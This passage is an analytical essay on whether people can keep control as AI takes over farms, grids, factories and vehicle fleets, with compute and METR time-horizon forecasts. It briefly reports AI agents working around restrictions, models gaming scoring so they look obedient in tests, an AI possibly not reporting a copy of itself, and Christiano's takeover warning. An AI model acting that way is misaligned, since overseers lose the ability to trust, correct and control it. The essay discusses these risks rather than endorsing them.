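If half of the errors each model misses come from a blind spot all three share, the three together still miss about 5% of errors. Crawford recognizes this danger and calls for a variety of models, partly because an AI might not report a copy of itself. Models from different companies may still share blind spots, since developers train them on much of the same text.

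Checking works best in mathematics. Crawford, in *What if humans mastered every aspect of nature?*, points out that mathematicians need not trust an AI's intuition because they can verify its results with formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. If such a proof ran to 10 million lines, a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to read it. Mathematicians could still trust the result, as long as they understood the question and the checking program. People would then have set the goal and verified the answer without following the work, much as Crawford hopes. Few questions about farming or law have answers that a computer can check this way.

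Chess suggests that the manager's role may not last. In his 1993 essay, Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won such a tournament online, beating teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. People have kept the owner's role, since they still decide whether to play and whom to watch.

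Owners can lose control too, because a board depends on the people who do the work. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A board that could not run its company without Crawford's AI workers would find them just as hard to overrule, even though they would never threaten to quit.

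Crawford warns that AI will not increase human agency automatically. He notes that students who let ChatGPT do their homework learn less, while those who use it with good prompts and a teacher's guidance can learn more. By default, the software does the work for them, so he urges developers to design AI for people who want to learn and make decisions. But he doesn't explain why customers would choose such products, when many students would rather have the finished essay. This is the weakest part of his reply, because Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on competition.

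### A farm, a grid, a factory and a fleet

What it would mean to be a manager or director varies among the essentials. Suppose that AI handles the daily running of a farm, a power grid, a factory and a fleet of driverless cars:

| | Who sets the goal | Who can notice an error | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | The farmer | The farmer, perhaps only at harvest | The farmer, who then needs another way to sow or spray in time |
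| Grid | Governments, regulators and operators | Instruments at once, people mostly afterwards | Operators, but only by cutting off customers |
| Factory | The owner | Gauges, inspectors and customers | The owner, or workers if there are any |
| Vehicle fleet | Passengers choose the destination, and the company decides the rest | Passengers and bystanders, one car at a time | The company or a regulator |

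A farmer can tell AI to grow wheat and see in autumn whether it did, but by then it is too late to correct a mistake made in spring. If most farms use the same model, one mistake could also affect all of them, as blight affected Ireland's nearly identical Lumper potatoes.

People have already handed the fastest decisions on the electricity grid to automatic systems. During the Iberian blackout, the peninsula lost its main links to its neighbours within 24 seconds of the first fault, which was too fast for people to confer. People control such a system by deciding in advance how it should respond and by investigating afterwards what it did. AI would do little to change this arrangement, as long as engineers could still work out why it had acted as it did.

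Toyota lets any worker on an assembly line pull a cord to signal a problem and, if necessary, stop the line. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run parts of its factories with nobody inside for up to 30 days at a time. Its managers can still stop production, but they depend on sensors to know when they should.

Two incidents involving driverless cars have already tested the last column of the table. In October 2023 a car run by the company Cruise hit a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, which was easy because few people relied on the cars, and the company withdrew its whole American fleet. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights in the same city. Cars run by another company, Waymo, sent so many requests for human confirmation that staff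 fell behind, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

People can keep setting the goals in all four cases, although a passenger has much less say than the company. The power to stop a system is easier to lose. It is of little use unless people have an alternative while the system is off, such as human drivers or an older tractor. Spare equipment and trained staff cost money, so owners will be tempted to get rid of them. Governments can require owners to keep them, as many already require hospitals to have backup generators.

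### A hundred assistants

Crawford estimates that each American will have the equivalent of 100 machine assistants by about 2037, to match the hundred servants' worth of energy they already use. He takes a human brain to perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 340 million Americans would need as much computing power as 34 billion brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's AI chips worldwide matched about 3.9 million brains, and Crawford assumes that the United States used 40% of this. The number of doublings still to come was therefore

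log2(34 billion / 1.56 million) ≈ 14.4

At ten months each, these take 12 years.

Newer figures bring the date forward. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip that Crawford treats as equal to one brain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which makes about 11.5 million American H100-equivalents, or one for every 30 Americans. New capacity now doubles every nine months. The time left from the end of 2025 would then be

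log2(34 billion / 11.5 million) × 9 months ≈ 8.6 years

So the assistants would arrive in 2034. A brain could be equivalent to a hundred times fewer or more operations than assumed, which would move the date to about 2029 or 2039.

All these dates assume that growth continues, and it has already slowed. Quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 2.5-fold growth requires spending to rise by a factor of 2.5/1.3 ≈ 1.9 annually. After eight years, that would come to about

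$1 trillion × 1.9^8 ≈ $170 trillion

This is more than the whole world now produces. If spending instead stayed at $1 trillion a year, it might buy about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 30% more each year after that. Americans would then get their hundred assistants around 2049. The earlier dates are plausible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster or chips improve much faster than they have.

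Energy is another obstacle. Crawford calculates that the chips would draw around 12 terawatts if they were all H100s, or about 35 kilowatts per American. That is nearly four times the power each American now uses for all purposes. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but they would have to improve a great deal.

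A chip with the power of a brain is also not equivalent to an assistant, because what it can do depends on its software, and it may serve many people or be used only to choose advertisements. Most Americans also wouldn't control their hundred assistants. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, so a customer can direct an assistant without owning one, but the owner can raise the price or end the service. Like the hundred servants' worth of energy, the hundred assistants are a better measure of what a country can do than of what each person in it can choose.

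### How soon people could lose control

AI agents can already work for long periods without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures this by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours on harder new tasks, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in

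log2(2,000 / 27) × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months

or around the autumn of 2028. METR's tasks mostly involve software, though, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to score.

Success half the time is much less than people expect of a power station or a lorry driver. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, one with a 27-hour horizon could do tasks with 99% reliability only if they took a person less than

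27 × log2(1/0.99) ≈ 0.4 hours

or about 23 minutes. The true figure is probably lower. On this assumption, asking for 80% reliability would cut the horizon to about a third, but METR's earlier tests found that it fell to a fifth. Low reliability matters less when people can check the result, because they can reject bad work and ask again. When they cannot check, they may not know which half of the work is wrong.

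OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents sometimes exceeded their instructions in 2026, for example by working around a restriction when they should have stopped.

Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. A model that has learned to do this could look obedient in every test.

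The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a calmer view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change much more slowly, and that this will determine how fast that transformation happens. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

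Christiano worries mainly about Vinge's second claim, that the machine will not be a tool, while Kapoor and his co-authors mostly answer the first, about pace. The history of farms, grids, factories and vehicles supports their view. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen built his engine, and a utility will want years of testing before it hands its grid over to AI. Such delays would give people time to notice gradual disempowerment and resist it, although competition could shorten them. Slow adoption would protect much less against the takeover Christiano fears, because AI companies do not have to wait for farmers or utilities before using their own models to design the next ones.
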